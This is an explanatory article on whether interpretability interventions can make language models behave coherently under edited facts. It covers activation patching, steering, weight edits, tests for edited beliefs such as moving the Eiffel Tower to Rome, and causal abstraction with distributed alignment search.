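# Can interventions on distributed representations give coherent counterfactual behaviour in language models?

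## What does it mean to change a fact inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The network picks up a great deal of factual information from training on large amounts of text, so it continues "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". This information is stored in two kinds of numbers. The weights are the billions of parameters that training sets and that stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are the values that the network uses the weights to compute anew for each prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how these numbers produce a model's behaviour, can change the answer to "Paris" by overwriting some activations while the model processes a prompt or by permanently altering some weights.

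Changing a model's answer to one question is a modest result. If the Colosseum were in Paris, the local language would be French and the nearest river would be the Seine, but the currency would still be the euro and the Eiffel Tower would still be in Paris. It is much less clear whether a model with the altered fact gets all of this right. That depends partly on where in the network the change is made and on what else is represented there.

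### From text to prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token then becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a series of layers updates that vector. The Llama-style model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers at each token position.

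The running vector at a token position is the residual stream. Every layer has two parts, and each part reads from the residual stream and adds its output back. Attention brings in information from the vectors at the same position and at earlier ones, never from later ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. If *h* stands for the state on entering a layer, the update runs as follows, in the simplified form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field:

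*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Since both steps are additions, the state at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. What an early layer added stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

After the last layer, a matrix (the unembedding) turns the state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. This happens at every position, but only the last position has access to the whole prompt, so the next token is chosen from the probabilities there. For a longer answer, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again.

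Many researchers treat the MLP as a key-value store from which the model retrieves facts, an interpretation that *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) sets out. In the simplest version, each MLP neuron has one vector that it compares with the incoming state (the key) and another that it adds to the residual stream when the match is strong (the value). On this view, the weights store the fact, and the activations carry it once a prompt has retrieved it.

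### One neuron or many

A model would be easiest to edit if it had one neuron per item, and something close to this does occur. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model for the MLP neuron that responded most strongly and consistently across varied prompts about one person or place. For Barack Obama, it was neuron 10,941 in layer 2. When they multiplied its activation by −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12 on a normalised scale, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppressing the selected neuron had this selective effect for 131 of 200 popular entities.

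They also ran the experiment in the other direction, replacing the name in a question with "X", giving the "X" an averaged, anonymous entity state, and switching on the original entity's neuron. On questions the model could answer normally, a correct answer appeared among the five likeliest next tokens 63 percent of the time, against 2 percent when they switched on another entity's neuron. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models they tested, and all the entities were famous. So switching on a single neuron can sometimes make a model recall facts about an entity, but researchers can't count on finding such a neuron.

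Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than its state has dimensions, so the concepts have to share units. The architecture also gives no individual unit in the residual stream a special role. Researchers therefore look for a concept in a direction, which is a pattern over many units, or in a subspace, which is spanned by a small set of directions. Information in this form is called a distributed representation.

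A made-up state with only two units shows why this matters for editing. Suppose the state carries the city of a landmark along the direction (0.6, 0.8), with strength 5 for Paris and −5 for Rome. It also carries the language of the prompt along the direction (0.8, −0.6), with strength 5 for English and −5 for Italian. An English prompt about the Colosseum gives

−5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1, −7)

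and an Italian prompt about the Eiffel Tower gives (−1, 7). To recover the city, multiply the state by the city direction entry by entry and add: 1 × 0.6 + (−7) × 0.8 = −5, which means Rome. Now a researcher wants to turn Rome into Paris in the English prompt, using the Italian prompt as the source of the new value.

| What the researcher copies from (−1, 7) | Resulting state | City strength | Language strength |
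|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, −7) | −5 (Rome) | 5 (English) |
| The second unit | (1, 7) | 6.2 (Paris) | −3.4 (Italian) |
| The whole state | (−1, 7) | 5 (Paris) | −5 (Italian) |
| The city component only | (7, 1) | 5 (Paris) | 5 (English) |

Copying the second unit changes the city but also affects the language, because that unit helps represent both. Copying the whole state also copies the Italian. Changing only the city requires the city direction, which researchers have to find in a real model. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, learns it by gradient descent. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and a change along one will slightly disturb others.

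The example also assumes that a state is a plain sum of concept vectors. Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that a plain sum loses order, so the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would have the same state. They bind each item to a role, such as "first" or "subject", before adding. For sentences like "the actor will see the chef", sums of these bound items accounted for over 60 percent of the variation in the states of three language models, which is a good approximation but leaves a sizeable part unexplained.

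### One activation patch, step by step

Activation patching replaces all or part of a model's internal state with the value it had when the model ran on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which Lincroft's group used on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect. The source prompt, which supplies the new value, is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The base prompt, whose run the researcher will alter, is "The Colosseum is in the city of".
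2. Run the model on the source prompt and store the state at "Tower" in layer 20. A quick way to inspect this state is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding early, as if layer 20 were the last. It ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.
3. Run the model on the base prompt. At layer 20, replace the state at "um", the last fragment of "Colosseum", with the stored one, and let the remaining layers run.
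4. Compare the outputs. The ordinary base run gives "Rome" and the patched run gives "Paris".

The patch doesn't change activations in layers before the twentieth or at tokens before "um", because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The change reaches later words in the prompt only through attention in the layers that follow, including "of", where the model makes its prediction.

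This is whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at one location without learning anything beforehand. As in the Italian example, copying the state at "Tower" also copies whatever else that state contains. The result therefore shows that this state was enough to produce "Paris" in this context, but not which part of it was responsible. It also doesn't show that the model stores the information only there. To test that, researchers repeat the patch across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

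The choice of prompts determines what a patch can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these two finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses those that make the answer a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. A patch that has no effect is also hard to interpret. If two components can each produce the old answer on their own, replacing one doesn't change the output, because the other still produces it.

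### Reading, activation edits and weight edits

Patching is one of several operations on a model's internals, and they differ in how much they change. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that learns from labelled examples to read a property from the internal state without changing it. The property might be whether a sentence is true or what part of speech a word is.

An activation edit changes the state during one run and leaves the weights alone. Besides patching, the main form is steering, which adds a vector to the state:

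new state = old state + α × *v*

The number α sets the strength. A common way to compute *v* is to average the states over prompts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that do not. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where the difference between a model's average state on requests it refuses and on requests it complies with gives a direction that can strongly raise or lower its tendency to refuse.

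A weight edit changes a few parameters to replace one stored fact. The ROME method, for example, makes a rank-one change to a single MLP matrix.

| Operation | How long the change lasts | Which tokens it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | There is no change | None |
| Activation patching | One run | The patched position, and later positions through attention |
| Steering | One run | The positions the researcher picks, and later ones through attention |
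| Weight edit | Every run, until someone reverses it | Any token of any prompt whose computation passes through the altered weights |

A language model produces one token per run, so to influence a whole paragraph, the software must either repeat an activation edit at each run or keep the altered states in memory. An activation edit also takes effect only partway through a run. An edit at layer 20 comes after the model has already processed "Colosseum" as a building in Rome, and whatever the first nineteen layers wrote at other positions is still there. A weight edit applies from the first token, for every user and every topic, so its side effects matter more and are harder to check.

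### Why a readable property may go unused

If a probe can predict the city from a hidden state, the state contains information about the city, but the model's answer may not depend on that information. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Or the property may be present but no later layer uses it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues measured this gap in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), using a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer factual True/False questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a state into thousands of features, and ranked the features both by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only about 12 percent of the top features in one ranking were also at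 the top of the other. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent.

The gap is real, but those figures overstate it. When the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent. The probe-only features therefore did affect behaviour, but less than their weights in the probe would suggest.

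We can test whether a model uses a property by changing the model's representation of it and observing the output. One version of this test, amnesic probing, deletes the probe's direction from the model's internal state and lets the run continue. If the answers change, the deleted information probably mattered, although the deletion may have removed something else too. If the answers stay the same, the model may not have used the information, or it may have had another copy elsewhere.

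### Where a model's states ordinarily lie

The states that real prompts produce in a model fill only a small, often curved part of the space of all possible vectors of 4,096 numbers. This part is called the activation manifold. For instance, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a model represents its running count of the characters in a line of text along a curve inside a six-dimensional subspace.

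Days of the week are the standard example. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer-28 states for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. These averages lie in calendar order around a ring.

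The team then moved the state from one day to another along two paths. The first was a straight line, as ordinary steering assumes, which crosses the empty middle of the ring. On this path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and in some of the team's tasks unrelated words became more likely than any sensible answer near the halfway point. The second path followed the curve of the ring, and probability passed through the days in order. For weekdays, the straight path scored 0.93 on a measure of distance from the model's natural outputs, and the curved path scored 0.34.

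Researchers disagree about how much of the ring the model's states occupy. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the state around the same kind of ring at layer 2, far from the output. The model's behaviour changed in steps, hardly at all near each day and rapidly between days. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web text, the states clustered at the seven days, with none in between. Mentioning a time of day shifted the state by at most 6 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. On this evidence, the states produced by ordinary text form seven separate clusters, and the ring is a line that researchers drew through them. Wurgaft's smooth transitions came from layer 28 of a 32-layer model, where the state is already close to a prediction, and Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes there.

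Patching can also produce a state outside the region that natural states occupy, even when it combines two natural states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural states fill a disc of radius *r* centred on the origin, then (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both natural states on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.4*r* from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They found that three common methods, including DAS, produce such states in practice, but they stress that this does not by itself invalidate a result.

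Some edits change the model's state much less. In experiments on Google's Gemma 3, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and added noise all produced states nearly parallel to the originals (cosine similarity above 0.99) and close to them in length. But angle and length are coarse checks. In the two-unit example, the state (1, 7) is exactly as long as the four states that ordinary prompts can produce, yet no ordinary prompt produces it.

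## What would count as coherent counterfactual behaviour?

Researchers have to decide which answers an edit should change before they can judge how far its effects extend. A common test case is an edit meant to make the model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome instead of Paris.

### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

Some answers clearly have to change. The tower is now in Italy, it is near the Colosseum instead of the Louvre, and a visitor at the Louvre needs a flight to reach it. Some of the affected questions don't mention the tower. The tallest structure in Paris, for example, is now the Tour Montparnasse.

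Other answers must not change. The tower is still about 330 metres tall, Gustave Eiffel's company still designed it, the Louvre is still in Paris, and the tower's local time is the same because Paris and Rome share a time zone.

The edit also leaves some questions open. Eiffel's company built the tower for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris. If the tower has always stood in Rome, perhaps Rome hosted the fair, or the company had another reason to build there. If someone moved the tower to Rome later, the history of 1889 is unchanged and Paris has an empty site by the Seine. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" fits all of these accounts. A model shouldn't be penalised for choosing one of them, but it should be for mixing them, for instance by stating that the tower has never left Rome and that visitors to the Paris fair climbed it.

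*But is it really in Rome?*, a LessWrong post, reports tests of this edit, made with the ROME method, mostly in the early OpenAI model GPT-2. When the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower", the model produced text that placed the tower in Rome. When the prompt was about Rome but didn't name the tower, the model produced text about the Colosseum, and when the prompt was about Paris, the text still placed the Eiffel Tower there. The tests used only a few prompts on an old model, but they show why a single question isn't enough to establish whether an edit worked.

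### Six tests of an edit

The example suggests six tests, which get harder roughly in this order.

| Test | Example | Coherent response |
|---|---|---|
| Edited answer | Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Rome |
| Paraphrases | Where do I go to climb the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Entailed facts | What is the tallest structure in Paris? | The Tour Montparnasse |
| Preserved facts | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? Where is the Louvre? | About 330 metres; Paris |
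| Open-ended use | Plan a weekend in Paris. | An itinerary without the tower |
| Survival under challenge | Are you sure? I thought it was in Paris. | Rome, with about as much confidence as for the Colosseum |

The line between paraphrase and entailment is less clear than the table suggests. The LessWrong post also reports an edit that changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. The model gave the new answer when the prompt named Darrieux, but still answered "French" when the prompt identified her through one of her films. A human reader would see the second prompt as a paraphrase of the first, but it is a two-hop question for the model, which has to get from the film to Darrieux before it can use the edited fact.

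Coherent behaviour also requires unrelated facts to stay the same, since a model that answered "Rome" to everything would pass the first two tests. The post cites a similar failure, in which a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

The benchmark RippleEdits covers the two middle tests, and researchers who implant facts by training use the term "belief depth" for a standard that includes the last one. Since it is sensible for a model to give up a false claim when it sees good evidence, a fair version of the last test compares how well the new fact and an old one hold up under the same pressure.

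### Why the right answer is often unclear

These tests depend on someone knowing the right answers, and Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody does. Philosophers have worked for decades on belief revision, or how a rational agent should fit new information into what it already believes, and they still haven't agreed on a full account. The paper lists twelve open problems for model editing, some inherited from belief revision and others new.

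Five problems concern what an edit should do. A new fact can be consistent with many possible worlds. For example, if Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both something else. The rational response also depends on background beliefs, so two models could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same edit. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source or surrounding conversation, so it is hard to say whether a model should accept it or doubt it. Researchers would like to test their methods on the most deeply held beliefs, but nobody can list what would follow if the moon were made of cheese. Working out consequences also takes computation that a model acting as an agent may need for its task.

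Three more problems concern benchmarks. If biologists learn that a new species is a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about how much. Some test items, such as the claim that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck, are too vague to have a right answer. Most benchmarks replace true answers with false ones, although editing is usually meant to correct mistakes. Corrections are harder to test because capable models make their mistakes on hard questions, which are also the hardest to label.

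The other four concern whether a model has editable beliefs. A model that learned from millions of authors may simulate many speakers instead of having one set of beliefs, so an edit might change what one simulated speaker says but not another. Or the model may be more like a database, with no built-in requirement to be consistent. Training on next-word prediction does little to teach a model to revise beliefs, so a few more steps of the same training may not trigger belief revision. A model can also express 80 percent confidence either by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80 percent sure", and an edit may change one without changing the other.

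To get around the lack of right answers, Hase's team built a small world in which they could calculate them. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people, places and jobs, based on the public database Wikidata, and trained an 83-million-parameter model on them from scratch. In this world a person's education affects their likely occupation. The team fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, which gives the correct probability of each occupation after an edit:

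P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

The sum runs over all schools the person might have attended. When an edit moves almost all the probability to a new school, the occupation probabilities have to change accordingly. For one person in the data, the most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician.

When an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the language model always gave the edited answer but gave the right dependent answer only 1 percent of the time. Before the edits, it had matched the Bayesian model on 97 percent of those dependent questions. The edits hardly changed its answers about other people. The model was tiny and the team tried only one editing method, so the result is weak evidence about larger models. But it shows that underspecification can't explain every failure, because the right answer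 here was known exactly. This suggests testing edits to real facts on questions with definite answers, and checking answers to open questions only for consistency with each other.

### What makes an internal state a belief?

Whether a model has a belief to edit depends on what counts as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for an internal representation of truth, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

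- **Accuracy:** what researchers read from the representation is mostly true, on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it treats equivalent sentences alike, and treats a sentence and its negation as opposites.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model's output depends on it in the way that behaviour depends on belief.

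No single requirement is enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that had detected true statements with over 80 percent accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, which suggests that the probes had learned something correlated with truth rather than truth itself. Accuracy also works differently for an edited fact, because the fact is usually false on purpose. Researchers therefore have to show that their method can read the model's beliefs about ordinary facts before they use it on the edited one.

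The use criterion comes closest to the open-ended test in the table. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain. If an edit makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation. But a belief affects behaviour only in combination with a goal. If an edit successfully moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome in a model's representation, and the model is told to lie about the tower's location, it should avoid answering "Rome". Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time, so their account doesn't settle how well an edited fact should hold up when challenged.

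### How coherent are unedited models?

It would be unfair to expect more coherence from an edited model than from an ordinary one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured the coherence of ordinary models by giving nine of them 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

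For each case they asked 16 questions that all depended on the same uncertain fact. Three asked how likely it was, and thirteen asked for a decision. Some of the decisions were the same choice in different words. Take a bet that wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Accepting is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *p* > 1/(*r* + 1)

At *r* = 2, a model should accept whenever its estimated probability *p* is above one third. It should make the same choice when the instructions set a threshold of one third or describe a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

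Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all the answers. They estimated it from the probability questions and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time (chance is 50) and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, whose answers also depended more on wording. These models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision phrased in other terms.

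The same weights don't always produce the same belief. In a follow-up with two of the models, Smolin and Wilder sampled five passages of reasoning about each case and then five probability estimates from each passage. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the passages. An edit could therefore appear to work in one conversation and fail in another without any change to the weights, so a test needs several samples per question.

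The study supports treating capable models as having something like beliefs, at least about a single uncertain event. It didn't test whether one fact changes the answers about another, which the Eiffel Tower example requires. A closer baseline would be the same model's answers to the same kinds of questions about the Colosseum, which really is in Rome. Hase and colleagues give a small example of why such a baseline matters. Their model's probabilities for a sentence and its negation should have added up to 1, but were off by an average of 0.22 before editing and 0.23 after. The edits hardly affected that problem, but they did cause the failures on occupations.

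### Average effects and single cases

Average scores can mislead even when the set of questions is fair. Suppose an editing method passes each of five tests on 80 percent of the facts it edits. If the failures always fall on the same facts, 80 percent of the edits pass all five tests. If the failures are independent, about 33 percent do, and if each edited fact fails exactly one test, none do. Coherence is a property of one edited fact across many questions, so researchers need to report how many tests each edit passes.

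A related problem is what an experiment can show about a single run. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claim. An association is a pattern in observed data, such as a probe's success in predicting the city from the model's state. An intervention claim is about what happens when researchers change something, such as how often the answer becomes "Rome" when they patch in the state from a Colosseum prompt. A counterfactual claim is about one case that has already happened, such as what a run that produced "Paris" would have produced if its state at layer 5 had been different.

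To answer the last question, one must infer from the observed run everything else that affected its outcome (abduction), change the state (action), and work out the result with everything else held fixed (prediction). Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching carries out only the action step, and that researchers often describe its results as if they had done all three. They used language models to compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Between 47 and 54 percent of the claims used wording that could imply a higher level of claim than the method supported, depending on how strictly one reads phrases such as "the circuit". The models' ratings agreed only moderately, so this is a rough estimate.

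The missing steps matter most when a model writes longer text, because it usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If an edited model describes the tower differently, the cause may be the edit or just a different random draw. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with a sampling method that adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This gives exactly the model's usual probabilities.

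Suppose the scores for the next word are 2.0 for "tall" and 1.5 for "old", and the random numbers added to them are 0.3 and 0.1. The totals are 2.3 and 1.6, so the model writes "tall". If an edit raises the score of "old" to 1.6, new random numbers might well produce "old", but with the same random numbers "tall" still has the higher total, 2.3 to 1.7. For a text that a model has already written, Ravfogel and colleagues infer random numbers that could have produced it and reuse them in the edited model. Other sampling methods could give the same probabilities but a different counterfactual text, so the result depends partly on the choice of sampling method.

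For a network with known weights, this fills most of the gap that Joshi and colleagues describe, because the random draw is the only part of a run that researchers can't compute from the prompt. The method shows what the model would have written after a given change to its state or weights, but that change may affect more than the tower's location. Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to common interventions, including steering and weight edits, in GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, and found considerable side effects. For example, interventions meant to change gender also changed unrelated parts of the text.

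## How does causal abstraction turn the question into a test?

To judge an edit, a researcher needs a prediction of what the model should do afterwards. Causal abstraction provides that prediction for tasks that a short algorithm can solve. The researcher writes down the algorithm, works out what it would output with one intermediate value changed, and checks whether the network gives the same output after the matching change to its internal state.

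### The commuting condition

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The network's variables are its activations. An intervention replaces one or more of the rules, most simply by fixing a variable at a chosen value. An alignment links the two models by assigning each variable of the algorithm a part of the network's state and a function that translates states of that part into values of the variable.

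The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

τ(*N*[*i*](*b*)) = *A*[ω(*i*)](δ(*b*))

Here *N*[*i*](*b*) is the network's run on input *b* under intervention *i*, and *A* is the algorithm. The functions δ, ω and τ translate inputs, interventions and results. The two steps commute, meaning that their order makes no difference.

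*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) uses the task of adding three numbers *X*, *Y* and *Z*, each from 1 to 10. One algorithm computes *P* = *X* + *Y* and then adds *Z*. For example, with the base prompt 2 + 3 + 4, *P* is 5 and the answer is 9. With the source prompt 6 + 1 + 7, *P* is 7 and the answer is 14. Copying *P* from the source into the base gives 7 + 4 = 11.

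An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the network, by patching only the part of the state that the alignment assigns to *P*. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 11, which is wrong for both prompts. Other hypotheses about what that part carries lead to other answers:

| What the swapped part carries | Its value in the source run | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
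| *X* | 6 | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| *X* + *Y* | 7 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| *Y* + *Z* | 8 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| *X* + *Y* + *Z* | 14 | 14 |

All four algorithms add correctly, so no amount of ordinary testing can tell them apart. A single swap can.

### Learning which part to swap

Early work looked for a separate group of neurons for each variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail in a network small enough to check by hand. Its two inputs are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

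*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The answer is "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. Under the algorithm, copying the first input's value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should change the answer to "true". Copying the neuron *h*₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is "false". Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees gives each input its own coordinate. If we then copy the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the sum is 1.88, so the answer is "true". The network does implement the algorithm, but a search over single neurons would not have found this.

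Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, learns the rotation. For one variable, the update is

*h* = *h*_base + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*_source − *R*ᵀ*h*_base)

The columns of the matrix *R* are *k* perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Multiplying a state by *R*ᵀ gives its *k* coordinates in the subspace, so the bracket is the difference between source and base within it. *R* converts that difference back into a change to the full state. The part of the state perpendicular to the subspace keeps its base value. In the earlier two-unit example, *R* is the city direction, so the update adds 10 × (0.6, 0.8) to (1, −7) and gives (7, 1), the state for Paris in an English prompt.

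Training finds *R* by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a base and a source prompt, and compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, such as 11.
2. Run the network on both prompts and apply the update with the current *R*.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the algorithm's answer a low probability.
4. Adjust *R* by gradient descent to reduce the loss, keeping its columns at right angles.

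The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed throughout. The researcher chooses the layer, the token position and the number of directions *k*.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same answer) ÷ (all swaps tested)

It needs a baseline. On a yes/no task, a swap that has no effect can still match the algorithm about half the time.

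### From toy tasks to Alpaca

Geiger and Wu's team first trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects, (*w*, *x*) and (*y*, *z*), were alike, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS aligned the network with an algorithm that first computes "*w* = *x*" and "*y* = *z*", reaching an IIA of 1.00. The best alignment found by a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60.

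They also fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00, for an algorithm with one variable for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. But they could split the subspace for the word relation almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words, so later layers could work out the relation from those. The equality subspace did not split in this way. A perfect IIA therefore shows that a swap has the predicted effect, but the subspace may hold the inputs to a variable instead of its value.

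Later in 2023, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the idea to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions. The prompt told it to answer yes only if a price lay between two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Their version of DAS also learns the size of the subspace. They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task:

| Intermediate value | Highest IIA |
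|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 |
| The range itself | 0.72 |

Alpaca answered 85 percent of the ordinary prompts correctly, so the two algorithms that check bounds scored about as high as the model's accuracy allowed. Random subspaces gave baselines of about 0.5 for those two and 0.6 for the midpoint and range algorithms, which scored only slightly above theirs.

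The transfer tests are better evidence. A subspace trained on the range 5.49 to 8.49 scored 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51. Another still scored 0.83 when the instruction asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". As a control, the team ran the same search on a model with random weights. It found subspaces with an IIA of up to 0.69, roughly the score from always giving the most common answer (0.66), but the score fell to zero in every transfer test. With enough dimensions to search, DAS can find a subspace that fits the training pairs by chance, but such a subspace fails on new prompts.

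### Comparing methods on the same tasks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares methods on fixed tasks, models and prompt pairs. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its label. For two-digit addition, it computes whether to carry a one. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, replacing the base's carry value with the source's removes the carry, so the answer should change from 42 to 32. The benchmark also covers facts about cities.

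The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What the method swaps | Position of the correct option | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| A subspace learned by DAS | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| The whole state | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) found that random subspaces scored 33 for the position and 26 for the carry. Whole-state patching does badly on the position partly because it also copies the answer label, so the network gives the source's letter instead of the base's letter at the new position. DAS did best across the whole benchmark, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that learns its directions from the algorithm's answers. Sparse autoencoder features did no better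 than plain neurons.

The carry results were weak in Llama and close to chance in Gemma-2 2B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not compute a carry, or may represent it in a curved form that a flat subspace misses. A low IIA is consistent with either explanation, because the experiment tests a proposed algorithm and a method of finding its variables together.

### What a score of 70 percent can mean

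Pîslar's team fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 until it added three numbers perfectly, then tested each hypothesis at every layer. They could swap *X*, *Y* and *Z* separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, every hypothesis except the total had a middling score. *X* + *Y* scored higher than the other two partial sums, probably because the model processes its input from left to right and can't use *Z* when it reaches *Y*.

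An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70 percent doesn't by itself show whether a hypothesis is mostly right or completely misleading. Suppose swaps always work when both prompts come from a group that makes up 84 percent of inputs, and always fail otherwise. For randomly drawn pairs, IIA is then 0.84 × 0.84, or about 70 percent. A subspace that fails at random on 30 percent of pairs gets the same score. In the first case, though, a researcher can find out which edits to trust by identifying the group.

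Pîslar and colleagues address this by using different algorithms for different inputs. They assign any input that no informative algorithm explains to a trivial one, which doesn't specify how the network computes the answer. The trivial algorithm is always accurate, so they report both IIA and the share of inputs that an informative algorithm covers. On a true/false logic task, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs at an IIA of 100 percent. One combination covered 75 percent and another 88 percent.

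Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the well-behaved inputs. They keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly and find a candidate alignment. They then draw a graph with prompts as points and connect two prompts if swaps between them work in both directions. They search the graph for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98 percent of pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict the bucket of a new prompt, to check that the grouping wasn't an accident of the sample.

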